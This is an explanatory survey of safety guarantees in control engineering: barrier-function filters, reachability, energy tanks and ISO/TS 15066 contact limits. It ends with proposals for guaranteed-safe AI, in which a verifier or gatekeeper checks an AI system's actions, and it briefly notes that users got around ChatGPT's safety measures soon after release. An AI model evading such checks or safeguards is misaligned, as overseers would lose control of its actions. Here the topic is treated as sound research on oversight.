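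The remedy is to require the forecast to end in a control-invariant set, called the terminal set. After the controller carries out the first action, the rest of the old plan is still valid and ends in the terminal set. Adding one action that keeps the state there gives a complete new plan. Therefore, if the model is exact and a plan exists at the start, a plan exists at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility.

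*Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) recommends a large terminal set, because a small one leaves fewer states from which a plan exists. If a one-second plan must end with the car stopped, the controller can handle speeds only up to 8 m/s. If the plan can end anywhere in the set s ≥ v²/(2a), one second is enough at any speed. But such sets are extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems, according to *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023), and one common compromise is to end every plan at rest.

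A predictive safety filter combines the two methods. It makes the smallest change to the proposed action that still leaves a plan with a safe ending. If a disturbance leaves no such plan, the version in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) temporarily relaxes the constraints and steers the system back towards states that have one. *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon* (2023) shows that barrier functions can also be built from short predictions. In a chaotic system, the prediction horizon can be much shorter than the Lyapunov time, so the forecast stays accurate for as long as the controller uses it.

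### When no permitted action remains

A filter works only if the actuators can deliver at least one action that satisfies its condition. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues give the example of adaptive cruise control, with the rule that the gap to the car ahead must be at least 1.8 seconds times one's own speed. At 22 m/s this is 39.6 metres. If the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s when the gap reaches that value, the car behind must brake at 12/1.8 = 6.7 m/s² to keep the rule, far more than passengers find comfortable. In simulation, their first filter exceeded the usual comfort limits. They then derived a smaller safe set in which the permitted braking is always enough. Within it, the filter treats the gap as a hard constraint and the desired speed as a soft one, which it relaxes when they conflict.

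Lane keeping works the same way. For a car that may drift at most 0.9 metres from the centre of its lane, the barrier function contains the sideways speed squared, divided by twice the largest sideways acceleration. If that acceleration is 2 m/s², a car drifting outward at 1 m/s needs 0.25 metres to stop drifting, so the steering must respond before the car is 0.65 metres from the centre.

Using distance alone as the barrier function does not work, even with unlimited brakes. With h = s, the rate of change is −v, which does not contain u, so no action can satisfy the condition if v is too high. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this difficulty. A common fix is to bound the speed by a multiple of the distance, v ≤ ks. But keeping to that limit requires a deceleration of up to kv. At 20 m/s with maximum braking of 8 m/s², k can therefore be at most 0.4, and the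 car must stay 50 metres away instead of the 25 metres it needs to stop.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests for linear systems that certify in advance a region where the filter always has a solution. Another approach keeps a backup manoeuvre available at all times and overrides a proposed action only if it would make the manoeuvre unsafe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods of this type.

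F-16 fighters already carry an automatic override, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which uses a single manoeuvre to pull the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a later count of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

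### The cost of computing the largest safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the standard way to compute the largest safe set. It treats control as a game against the worst possible disturbance and finds the states from which that disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. Over an infinite time horizon, the remaining states form a control-invariant set (*Beyond Terminal Constraints*, 2026).

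The usual method stores a value at every point of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, wrote a solver fast enough to recompute small problems while a robot is moving. With four variables and 31 grid points for each, it takes 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor. With 51 points for each, it takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times too long for a controller that acts 30 times a second. A robot arm with six joints has 12 state variables, so 51 points for each would require about 3 × 10²⁰ grid points. Weekly and Bayen accept four variables as the method's practical limit.

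Neural networks can handle much larger problems. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) learned safe sets for benchmark problems with up to 80 variables. But a learned set may wrongly include dangerous states, and *ConDR* (2026) points out that such methods are exact only in the limit where the error in the underlying equation vanishes everywhere. *ConDR* therefore trains its network to overestimate the unsafe set, which causes some false alarms.

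Any control-invariant set within the acceptable set is enough for a guarantee, so a controller doesn't need the largest safe set. With a smaller set, however, the filter has to intervene more often.

### Filters that freeze and other agents

Suppose a robot's goal is a point directly behind a wide, flat wall, and its planner always proposes moving straight towards that point. When the robot reaches the wall, the filter removes the part of the motion that points into it, so the robot slides along the wall until it is directly opposite its goal. There the filter removes all of the proposed motion, and the robot stays for ever. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies these unwanted resting points, along with filters that make a system circle endlessly or move away without limit.

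The filter guarantees only safety, so such a case is not a failure of the filter. Ames and colleagues recall Leslie Lamport's distinction from computer science between safety, which means that bad things never happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. Reaching the goal is a liveness property and needs a planner that can find a way round the wall. Standing still can also be unsafe, for instance on a railway crossing.

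A filter can treat the choices of other drivers and pedestrians as a disturbance with known limits. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, and the one in front can brake at 10 m/s² while the one behind can brake at only 8 m/s². They need 20 and 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 5 metres is enough if the second driver reacts instantly. If the first car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 25 metres. The guarantee depends on the assumed limit, and a very cautious limit can prevent the car from making progress in traffic.

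### Tests on robots

Several recent tests used filters on real machines. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), an operator steered a humanoid robot's hand towards an obstacle four times, and each time the filter altered the motion and prevented a collision. Printed markers showed the robot where the obstacle was, which made sensing much easier than usual.

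*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a wheeled delivery robot with barrier functions learned entirely from simulated warehouses. The robot completed all ten obstacle courses with each of two filters, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. The barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, where the guarantee no longer applies, but an extra margin around each obstacle prevented collisions when this happened.

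A larger test shows how much of the theorem's protection can be lost in practice. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) added a filter to a neural network that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Five ellipsoids enclose the gripper, wrist and forearm, and a sixth encloses an object that the arm must not disturb. The filter keeps the five apart from the sixth. The filter takes about 2 milliseconds per step on an ordinary processor.

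| Test | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: arm disturbed the object | 65.6% | 27.3% |
| Simulation: task completed without disturbing it | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Real arm: touched the object | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 |
| Real arm: completed the task | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

The simulated figures are averages over six conditions, five of which had a moving object, and moving the object by one millimetre counted as disturbing it. In separate simulations with stationary objects, the filter raised the share of runs in which the arm avoided the object but did not finish its task from 1.5% to 21.9%, a drawback of the kind that the frozen robot illustrates.

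If all its assumptions held, the filter would prevent every collision between the enclosed parts and the object. Imperfect sensing explains only some of the failures. In one condition, the arm disturbed the object in 22.4% of runs when it relied on cameras, and still in 18.4% when the filter received the object's exact shape and motion. Agarwal also notes that the filter only approximates how the arm's links move, holds each command fixed between steps, and does not account for the object's velocity. When no action satisfies all the constraints, it carries out the network's original proposal, with no guarantee that it is safe. In 6 of 624 runs, the model that names the hazard picked a phrase that led the filter to guard the wrong object.

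## Passivity and energy tanks in robot control

The filters in the last section mostly keep a robot away from things, but a robot that wipes a table, plugs in a cable or guides a patient's arm has to touch them. During contact, the robot and whatever it touches form a single system, and the designer rarely has equations for the part outside the robot. A cushion, a steel plate and a person's hand respond differently to the same push. Groothuis, Folkertsma and Stramigioli (2018), in *A General Approach to Achieving Stability and Safe Behavior*, therefore treat the environment as part of the system rather than only as a disturbance.

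The energy exchanged through contact can be calculated even when the partner's dynamics are unknown, because the power crossing the point of contact is force times velocity. Both sides move at the same velocity there and exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so any energy the robot gives out through the contact goes into its partner. A limit on the energy the robot can give out therefore holds whatever it touches.

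### The passivity inequality

Let u be the outside force on the robot at the point of contact, and let y be the robot's velocity there. The robot is passive if it has a storage function V of its state x, never negative, such that

V(x(t)) − V(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ y(s)u(s) ds

for every force u and every time t. The integral is the energy supplied from outside, so the stored energy never rises by more than that supply. And because V cannot fall below zero, nobody can extract more than V(x(0)) beyond what they put in. For example, a mass m with friction d obeys m dv/dt = −dv + u. With V = ½mv², dV/dt = uv − dv², which is at most uv, so the mass is passive.

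Two connected passive systems are again passive. Let system 1 be the robot and system 2 the object, which takes the robot's velocity as its input and pushes back with a force y₂. Then u₂ = y₁ and u₁ = e − y₂, where e is any further outside force, and

d(V₁ + V₂)/dt ≤ u₁y₁ + u₂y₂ = (e − y₂)y₁ + y₁y₂ = ey₁.

If e = 0, the total stored energy never increases. The proof does not need the object's equations, so the bound holds even if the object is a double pendulum, whose joint motion may be chaotic.

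This argument also proves that the earlier loop dx/dt = −x + w, dw/dt = −w − 4x is stable, which the small-gain theorem could not prove. Both halves are passive, and their total storage x²/2 + w²/8 changes at the rate −x² − w²/4. Two systems can react strongly to each other and remain stable as long as neither generates energy.

### How a passive object can destabilise a robot

Suppose a robot holds its position with a virtual spring: its motors imitate a spring of stiffness 100 N/m, but their force lags behind the position with a time constant of 0.1 seconds. The robot's moving mass is 1 kg and its friction is 8 N·s/m. Without a load, the robot settles after a push. If it grips a load of more than 2.2 kg, it oscillates with growing amplitude, even though the load generates no energy. Because of the lag, the spring pulls too weakly as the robot moves away and too strongly as it returns, so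 the spring adds energy on every swing. If the friction is at least 10 N·s/m, which is the stiffness times the lag, the robot is passive and no load can destabilise it.

Khong and van der Schaft (2017), in *The converse of the passivity and small-gain theorems for input-output maps*, prove a general result of this kind for a class of linear systems. If the response of such a system stays within the same bound whichever passive system it is connected to, then it must itself be passive and dissipate some energy whenever it moves. They credit Colgate and Hogan with a 1988 proof for the simplest linear systems. For nonlinear systems they cite Stramigioli, who showed in 2015 that if a robot is not passive, then for any amount of energy one can construct a passive environment that extracts more than that amount from it.

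These theorems require stability with every passive partner, which may be more than a task needs. The robot above is stable if it never lifts more than 2 kg. Califano, Rashad and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems*, acknowledge that many control engineers do not consider passivity necessary. They also point out that some tasks, such as walking, need a continuous supply of energy that a purely passive design cannot provide.

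### Building an energy tank

A controller that imitates springs and dampers with fixed settings and no lag is automatically passive. An energy tank extends this guarantee of passivity to any force w the controller might apply. The tank is a number z in the robot's software, with stored energy T = ½z². It only keeps track of energy, while the motors draw their power from the electricity supply.

The next step connects the tank to the robot without loss. While the robot moves at velocity v, the force w gives it energy at the rate wv. The software therefore changes z at the rate

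dz/dt = −wv/z, so that dT/dt = z dz/dt = −wv.

The tank loses exactly the energy the robot gains. If H is the robot's own energy, the sum H + T can grow only through outside forces, so the robot and tank together are passive for any w.

The formula for dz/dt fails when the tank is empty, because it divides by z. Califano and colleagues therefore add a cut-off rule with a small reserve ε. The controller applies w if T is at least ε or if the action would refill the tank. Otherwise, it applies no force. Braking moves energy from the robot into the tank, so the controller can still brake when the tank is empty.

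Their example is a mass m that starts from rest under a constant force F, with 1 joule in the tank. The velocity is Ft/m, so

T(t) = 1 − F²t²/(2m),

which reaches zero at t = √(2m)/F. For 1 kg and 1 newton this is 1.41 seconds, when the mass has moved one metre and reached 1.41 m/s. The cut-off rule stops the force just before then, but it does not stop the mass, which coasts on at almost that speed.

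An earlier proposal tried to avoid the cut-off rule with an exponential tank, T = e^z, which is positive for every finite z. Califano and colleagues show that this tank also fails at t = √(2m)/F. The energy the mass gains does not depend on the formula for T, so e^z must still fall to zero at that time, which sends z to minus infinity. The controller therefore still needs the cut-off.

### A large budget restrains nothing

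With 1,000 joules in the tank instead of 1, the same mass accelerates for a kilometre and reaches 45 m/s before the rule takes effect. The system is formally passive throughout, but until the tank runs low, the controller behaves exactly as it would without one. *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics* (Zanella, Palli and colleagues, 2023) calls a carelessly filled tank a trick for proving passivity, with little significance for work in unstructured environments.

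A passive robot can therefore still be unsafe. The inequality limits the total energy the robot can release, but not how suddenly it releases it. Groothuis and colleagues note that even limited energy can injure someone if delivered in the wrong way. *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) calculates that 1 joule is enough to move a 5 kg arm at more than 0.6 m/s. In its tests, a robot with a 1-joule tank moved suddenly at start-up and chattered when a person deflected it.

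Refilling the tank makes the problem worse, because many designs refill it with the energy lost to damping, and a long quiet period can build up a large reserve. *Admittance Control Parameter Adaptation for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) warns that without an upper limit on the tank's energy, the robot remains passive but can show "practically unstable behaviors".

A tank that is too small interrupts the task. Stiffening a compressed virtual spring adds energy to it. At a compression of 5 cm, raising the stiffness from 500 to 1,500 N/m takes 1.25 joules from the tank. In *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (2026), repeated increases in stiffness emptied a tank after about 15 seconds, and the robot could no longer become as stiff as the task required. The paper's own method offsets the added energy by adjusting the robot's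 virtual inertia instead of using a tank.

Some designers add a safety rule to a passive controller, find that the rule destroys passivity, and then use a tank to restore it. Califano and colleagues also object to this practice, because it is unclear what the tank adds if the rule already makes the robot safe.

### Task budgets, power limits and barrier functions

One reply to these criticisms is to derive the budget from the task. The task energy is the smallest initial energy that lets the robot finish without emptying the tank. If designers set the budget slightly above this, an empty tank usefully indicates that something unusual has happened. The task energy depends on both the controller and the task, so designers often have to estimate it by simulation.

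Another reply is to limit power as well as energy. The layer in *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) multiplies each command by

γ = min(1, P/p, E/(pΔt)),

where p is the size of the power that the command would transfer, P is the power limit, E is the energy left and Δt is the length of a time step. With a limit of 2 watts, the 5 kg arm needs at least half a second to acquire 1 joule from its motors. However, the formula charges braking in the same way as acceleration, so an empty tank also cancels a command to brake. The cut-off rule of Califano and colleagues avoids this.

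A barrier function can also impose the limits. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, review a tank that uses one to limit power smoothly, which avoids the chattering that on-off switching can cause. The tank keeps the energy bounded, but the designer cannot set strict upper limits on energy and power at the same time. They also review a safety filter that enforces the remaining budget and can switch budgets according to which part of a person's body is nearest.

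### People as active partners

The theorem about connected systems assumes that both systems are passive, but human muscles generate energy. *Variable Admittance Control of a Hand Exoskeleton for Virtual Reality-Based Rehabilitation Tasks* concludes that the passivity criterion should not be applied directly to a robot attached to a limb. *On the Value of Estimating Human Arm Stiffness during Virtual Teleoperation* cites experiments in which the human arm changed from passive to active depending on the task and the size of the disturbing force.

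A robot can compensate for the energy a person adds by dissipating more than that amount. If the person's arm acts like a friction of −4 N·s/m, the robot needs more than 4 N·s/m of its own. But friction makes a robot sluggish, so it helps to know how much is necessary. *Upper-limb Geometric MyoPassivity Map for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) measures how much energy the arm can absorb and how this varies with the direction and frequency of the motion and with muscle activation.

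A person can also increase the force a robot applies just by blocking its motion. In *Compliant Non-Prehensile Pushing Manipulation*, Cufino, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that pushes a rack of test tubes across a table through a virtual spring. If someone holds the rack back, the error grows and the planner moves the far end of the spring further ahead, so the force keeps rising. For a spring of 500 N/m whose far end advances at 0.1 m/s, the force rises by 50 newtons every second. Cufino and colleagues pass the planner's commands through an energy tank, which slows the far end when the tank's energy runs low.

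The energy limit caps the force only indirectly, because the force also depends on stiffness. A spring of stiffness K that stores energy E pushes with force √(2KE), so a 2-joule limit allows about 45 newtons at 500 N/m but 141 newtons at 5,000 N/m.

The controller in *Interactive Force-Impedance Control* (2025) accounts for the person's contribution separately, using an energy tank with two chambers. One chamber supplies the energy for the robot's own pushing, and the other absorbs the energy from non-passive interaction. When either runs low, the robot gradually stops actively pushing but keeps its spring-like behaviour.

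### Learned policies behind energy limits

A tank accepts any force, so it can also be wrapped around a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that a neural network has learned. Zanella and colleagues (2023) tested this in simulation with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error to earn more reward. In each time step, their tank lost energy equal to the motor torque times the change in joint angle, which is exactly the energy supplied if the torque stays constant during the step. Braking returned no energy to the tank, so its level could never rise.

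Zanella and colleagues first tested the tank with an existing policy that opens a door with a seven-jointed arm. They ran the policy 100 times without a tank and took the highest energy use as the task energy, which set the tank's budget. Then they applied an outside force strong enough to exhaust that budget. Energy use kept growing without the tank but stopped at the budget with it. The test confirmed the limit on energy but not that the arm could still open the door. If runs are independent, the next normal run has about a 1% chance of using more energy than the highest of the first 100, so the researchers recommend a slightly larger budget.

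In the second test, a policy learned to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there, with five random seeds for each version. One version trained without a tank, and the other had a tank with a budget equal to the first version's task energy. A training episode ended whenever the tank ran out. The reward could never be negative, because otherwise the policy might have learned to empty the tank to end the episode early. Both versions reached almost the same reward and the same final accuracy, but the version without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy during training. The version with a tank learned more slowly but finished with a lower task energy, so the budget had changed how it performed the task.

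Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, moved from simulation to a real arm, which had to find its way through a maze by touch. They limited energy to 6 joules and power to 0.5 watts. In simulation, a policy trained without energy limits consistently broke the power limit, but completed every run once a filter enforced both limits. Policies trained with an energy budget used less energy. Adding a power limit during training made the policy too cautious, so it completed only 62 of 100 test runs on average, with large differences between seeds. On the real arm, the policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all three of their trials. The one trained without them failed one of three, when it pressed too hard at a turn, but three trials are too few to establish a difference.

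In *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026), a large model uses camera images and written instructions to propose how stiff, heavy and damped the arm should feel, but it never commands the motors directly. A shield checks the proposal 250 times a second. It raises the damping if necessary, draws the energy for any increase in stiffness or virtual mass from a tank, and applies only as much of the change as the stored energy allows. The proof of passivity doesn't depend on where the proposals come from.

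When Cao, Li and You tested 1,000 deliberately bad proposals, 50.5% violated the passivity condition without the shield and none did with it. The shield enforces that condition, so this result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. On a real arm, the system inserted a connector in 27 of 30 trials, compared with 18 of 30 for a conventional energy-tank controller, and no trial exceeded the force limits.

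Cao, Li and You point out that passivity does not limit the peak force, so their system has a separate force monitor. The monitor slows the arm when the sideways force reaches 15 newtons and stops it at 25. In 192 simulated insertions, the system never violated the passivity condition, but it still exceeded the force or torque limits in about nine.

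## Force and speed limits for robots that touch people

Many factories already follow a standard that limits the force of a contact, which passivity alone does not do. In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, which gives a maximum force for each of 12 regions of the body and a maximum pressure for each of 29 points on it. In power and force limiting mode, a robot may move on its own among people without a fence, as long as any contact would stay below these limits. The designer has to decide in advance which parts of the body the robot could hit and whether it could trap them, but nobody has to forecast whether or when a worker will reach into its path.

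In 2025 ISO moved these limits into Annex M of ISO 10218-2, part of its main safety standard for industrial robots. Zanella and colleagues confirm in their detailed 2026 review of the limits that the values did not change. But the revision lets designers verify only a complete application as collaborative, including its tools and workpieces, and not a robot by itself. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots illustrates why by asking whether an application is acceptable if a force-limited robot is handling a knife.

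### From a force limit to a speed limit

The limits apply to the force on a person, but before a collision a robot can control only its speed. Zanella and colleagues relate force to speed with a simple model. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v towards the body part, a mass m_H at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue.

The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy has then fallen by

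½ · m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H) · v²,

and the spring holds the difference. A spring that pushes with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting F to the permitted maximum and solving for the speed gives

v_max = F_max/√(kμ), where μ = m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H).

The table applies this to a Franka Emika Panda, a light seven-jointed arm with an effective mass of 5.545 kg under the standard's rule. The body values come from the specification, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). The force limit doubles for brief contact, except on the head and face. A trapped body part cannot recoil, so m_H is infinite and μ equals m_R.

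| Body part | Force limit, trapped / brief | Stiffness k | Mass m_H | Top speed if free to recoil | Top speed if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 140 / 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.39 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| Chest | 140 / 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.80 m/s | 0.38 m/s |
| Face | 65 / 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

A robot arm may move faster near a free hand than near a chest because the hand is light enough for the robot to push aside. If the hand is trapped, the robot's permitted kinetic energy falls from 5.4 joules to 0.13 joules, so an energy tank holding 1 joule would allow far too much energy in that case.

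The speed v is relative to the person. If a worker's hand moves towards the robot at 1 m/s, the 1.39 m/s limit allows the robot to move towards the hand at only 0.39 m/s. Applying the limit therefore requires an upper bound on the person's speed, but not a forecast of their movements. Zanella and colleagues point out that even a stationary robot cannot protect someone who runs into it.

How much a robot rebounds from a collision does not affect the speed limit in ISO/TS 15066, because rebound happens after the force has peaked. Zanella and colleagues make this point in reply to *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023), which calls the limit severely conservative, partly because the standard's derivation assumes a collision without any rebound. But energy lost before the peak, for instance in padding, would make the formula too cautious.

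### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz for DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. According to DGUV, the 100 volunteers were healthy and aged 18 to 66, and 57 were men. A machine pressed a small square plunger with rounded edges against 29 points on the body, with the body part fixed in place, and recorded the pressure at which pain began.

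DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) explains that each limit is the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds. About three-quarters of the volunteers would have begun to feel pain at the limit, so a robot that presses as hard as the pressure limit allows will cause slight pain to most people. The limits therefore differ from the certificates in earlier sections, which hold for every state in a region.

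The force limits, which the speed formula uses, come from a different source, a review of 180 publications that looked for forces causing less than the mildest grade on a standard injury scale. The limits are doubled for brief contact because two older studies suggest a factor of at least two. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) describes most of the limits in ISO/TS 15066 as provisional. Behrens and Pliske ran three studies with a pressing device and a pendulum to supply better values for the next revision, but the 2025 standard kept the old ones. Their physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because pressure on nearby nerves could make a volunteer lose consciousness.

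None of the Mainz volunteers was a child or in poor health, so the results may not apply to people who bruise or break bones easily. The standard doesn't cover places open to the public, which partly avoids this problem, but even a healthy workforce includes people more sensitive than the typical volunteer.

Using pain as a substitute for injury is cautious in one respect, because pain usually begins at lower loads. Zanella and colleagues add that there is hardly any good data on mild injuries, because most injury thresholds come from cadavers, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. But the limits do not address the strain of long or repeated contact, such as carrying a load with a robot all day. A painless push could also knock someone over, which DGUV says must not happen.

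### Trapped hands, sharp edges and the robot's mass

The specification lowers the force limit for a trapped body part, but Zanella and colleagues object that it keeps the same collision model, in which the body part can still recoil. For a hand and the Panda arm, that calculation permits a speed of 0.69 m/s. If the hand cannot move, setting m_H to infinity gives a force of about 450 newtons at that speed, more than three times the 140-newton limit.

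Sharp tools require the pressure limit as well. Behrens and Pliske show that the permitted force grows in proportion to the contact area until it reaches the force limit, and then stays constant. On the back of the hand, where the lower of the two pressure limits is 190 N/cm², the force limit is reached at about 0.74 cm². An edge that touches 0.1 cm² may press with 19 newtons, which reduces the permitted speed near a trapped hand from 0.22 to 0.03 m/s. The force limit already applies to the hand at 1 cm², so doubling the contact area to 2 cm² would not double the permitted speed there, as Zanella and colleagues suggest it would.

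Tissue is also not an ideal spring. If it stiffens as it compresses, a value of k measured under a light load is too low for a hard impact. Doubling k reduces the permitted speed by 29%.

For the robot's mass, the standard uses half the mass of the moving parts plus the load. The mass that a person actually feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of motion, much as a door is harder to push near its hinge than at its handle. With J the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point, M the arm's inertia matrix and **u** the direction of impact, the effective mass is

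m_u = 1/(**u**ᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ **u**).

This can be larger or smaller than the standard's figure, so the simple rule makes the robot needlessly slow in some postures and too fast in others. Because the speed limit depends on mass, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi program the arm to respond as if it were lighter, which permits higher speeds.

### Measured collisions

Tests with real robots show that the formula can predict too little force or too much. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, drove four commercial arms into a measuring device that imitates a hand unable to move. At speeds where the formula, with an infinite m_H, predicts no more than 280 newtons, the measured peaks ranged from 228 to 427 newtons. The researchers did not test the higher speeds that the formula allows for a free hand, because they expected forces above the device's limit of 500 newtons. For the back and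 shoulders, the formula mostly overestimated the force, often by more than 100 newtons.

Impact force varies greatly with position. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, recorded 934 impacts of two arms moving down onto a similar device. They fitted an equation for the force in terms of speed, distance from the robot's base and height. At 0.2 m/s, the equation gives the following values for the UR10e, an arm made by Universal Robots.

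| Position of the UR10e's impact | Force from the fitted equation | Force from the standard's formula, trapped hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52 m from the base, 0.14 m above it | about 400 N | 212 N |
| 0.80 m from the base, 0.40 m above it | about 167 N | 212 N |

A single speed limit for the whole workspace is therefore too high close to the base and too low further out. The safe speed also depends on how the robot reacts to an impact. The UR10e bounced back after each one, while the other arm, a KUKA, kept pressing and oscillating. If the UR10e's impacts count as brief contact, with a limit of 280 newtons, it can safely move at 0.36 m/s in the second position, compared with only 0.13 m/s under the formula for a trapped hand.

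Kirschner and colleagues found that the specification defines brief contact sometimes by its duration and sometimes by whether the body part can recoil. If an arm strikes a hand lying on a table and bounces back, the contact meets the first definition but not the second, so it is unclear whether it counts as brief. Two careful engineers could therefore approve very different speeds for the same robot. Kirschner and colleagues recommend measuring the forces instead of relying on the formula.

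*Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports that 60 impacts at 0.4 m/s averaged 98 newtons, below the 140-newton limit. The reported spread was 44 newtons, so some impacts may have exceeded the limit.

### The cost in performance

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much speed the Panda arm loses when its designers know less about a possible collision. In the baseline case, the designers know which body part the arm might hit, know that the person can recoil, and use the arm's exact effective mass. The table shows the percentage of the baseline speed that remains under more cautious assumptions.

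| Body part | Standard's mass rule | Body part may be trapped | Both | Both, and the contact may be with the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 90% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| Upper arms and elbows | 74% | 40% | 22% | 6% |
| Chest | 57% | 49% | 27% | 6% |
| Face | 70% | 85% | 47% | 46% |

(Their baseline speeds for the hand and chest are somewhat higher than the force limits above would give. This does not affect the first three columns, where the force limit cancels out, but it makes the loss in the last column look slightly larger for those two regions.)

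In the most cautious case, the robot arm may move at only 0.10 m/s anywhere a person might be. A robot that could reliably recognise a person's arm or torso, and rule out trapping, could move more than ten times as fast, but its safety would then depend on its cameras and the software that interprets them. The slow robot needs neither, which is one reason many small companies accept the lower speed.

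Measurement is also slow. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that checking three contact points for two body parts takes about 5.2 hours, and that engineers have to repeat the work whenever they change the robot's task or surroundings. This largely defeats the purpose of a robot that a small factory can quickly move from one job to another.

### Mobile robots and humanoids

ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of mobility when a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform (ISO, 2025). It also excludes service robots, consumer products, medical uses and any place open to the public. The force limits can therefore apply to the arms of a humanoid working in a factory, but the standard does not cover the hazards of its walking, or humanoids in homes.

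The clearest gap in these limits is falling. An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely, but a two-legged robot that loses power may collapse onto someone. If the centre of mass of a 60 kg humanoid drops by half a metre, it releases about 290 joules, whereas the limit for brief contact with the chest corresponds to 1.6 joules stored in the tissue. Limiting the speed of the arms does not prevent such a fall, so the robot also needs a guarantee that it will stay upright or fall away from people. In 2025 an ISO working group began drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to keep their balance.

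## Safety specifications for AI actions written as invariants

The force limits for robot arms do not require predicting what a worker will do. Some AI researchers want to restrict AI systems in general in a similar way. Designers would specify which conditions in the world are acceptable, and a program would check each action the AI system proposes against that specification before the action takes effect.

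### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known proposal of this kind is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define it by three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states precisely which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which provides evidence that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

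The evidence may be a proof or a proven upper bound on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone is too weak because testers can miss serious faults. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

The world model may be incomplete, and how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the use, but it should cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it should also over-approximate these effects by allowing for everything that could happen and possibly more.

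Over-approximation connects the proposal to invariant sets. Let F(x, a) be the set of states that could follow if the AI takes action a in state x, and let G(x, a) be the set that the model allows. The model is sound if G(x, a) always contains F(x, a). Now let S be a set of acceptable states, and suppose a checking program permits an action only if G(x, a) lies entirely inside S. If the model is sound, F(x, a) lies inside S too. A system that starts in S therefore stays in S at every step, provided that every state in S has at least one permitted action.

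Even a very vague model can support this proof. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50. The prediction can be accurate without being exact, and it doesn't require complete data about the present state. Nobody can model people's behaviour closely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and checking the specification against each one. But G could become so large that no action passes the check.

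### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop tools for such guarantees. David Dalrymple, first author on the 2024 proposal, led it for almost three years. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a program that checks the AI's outputs.

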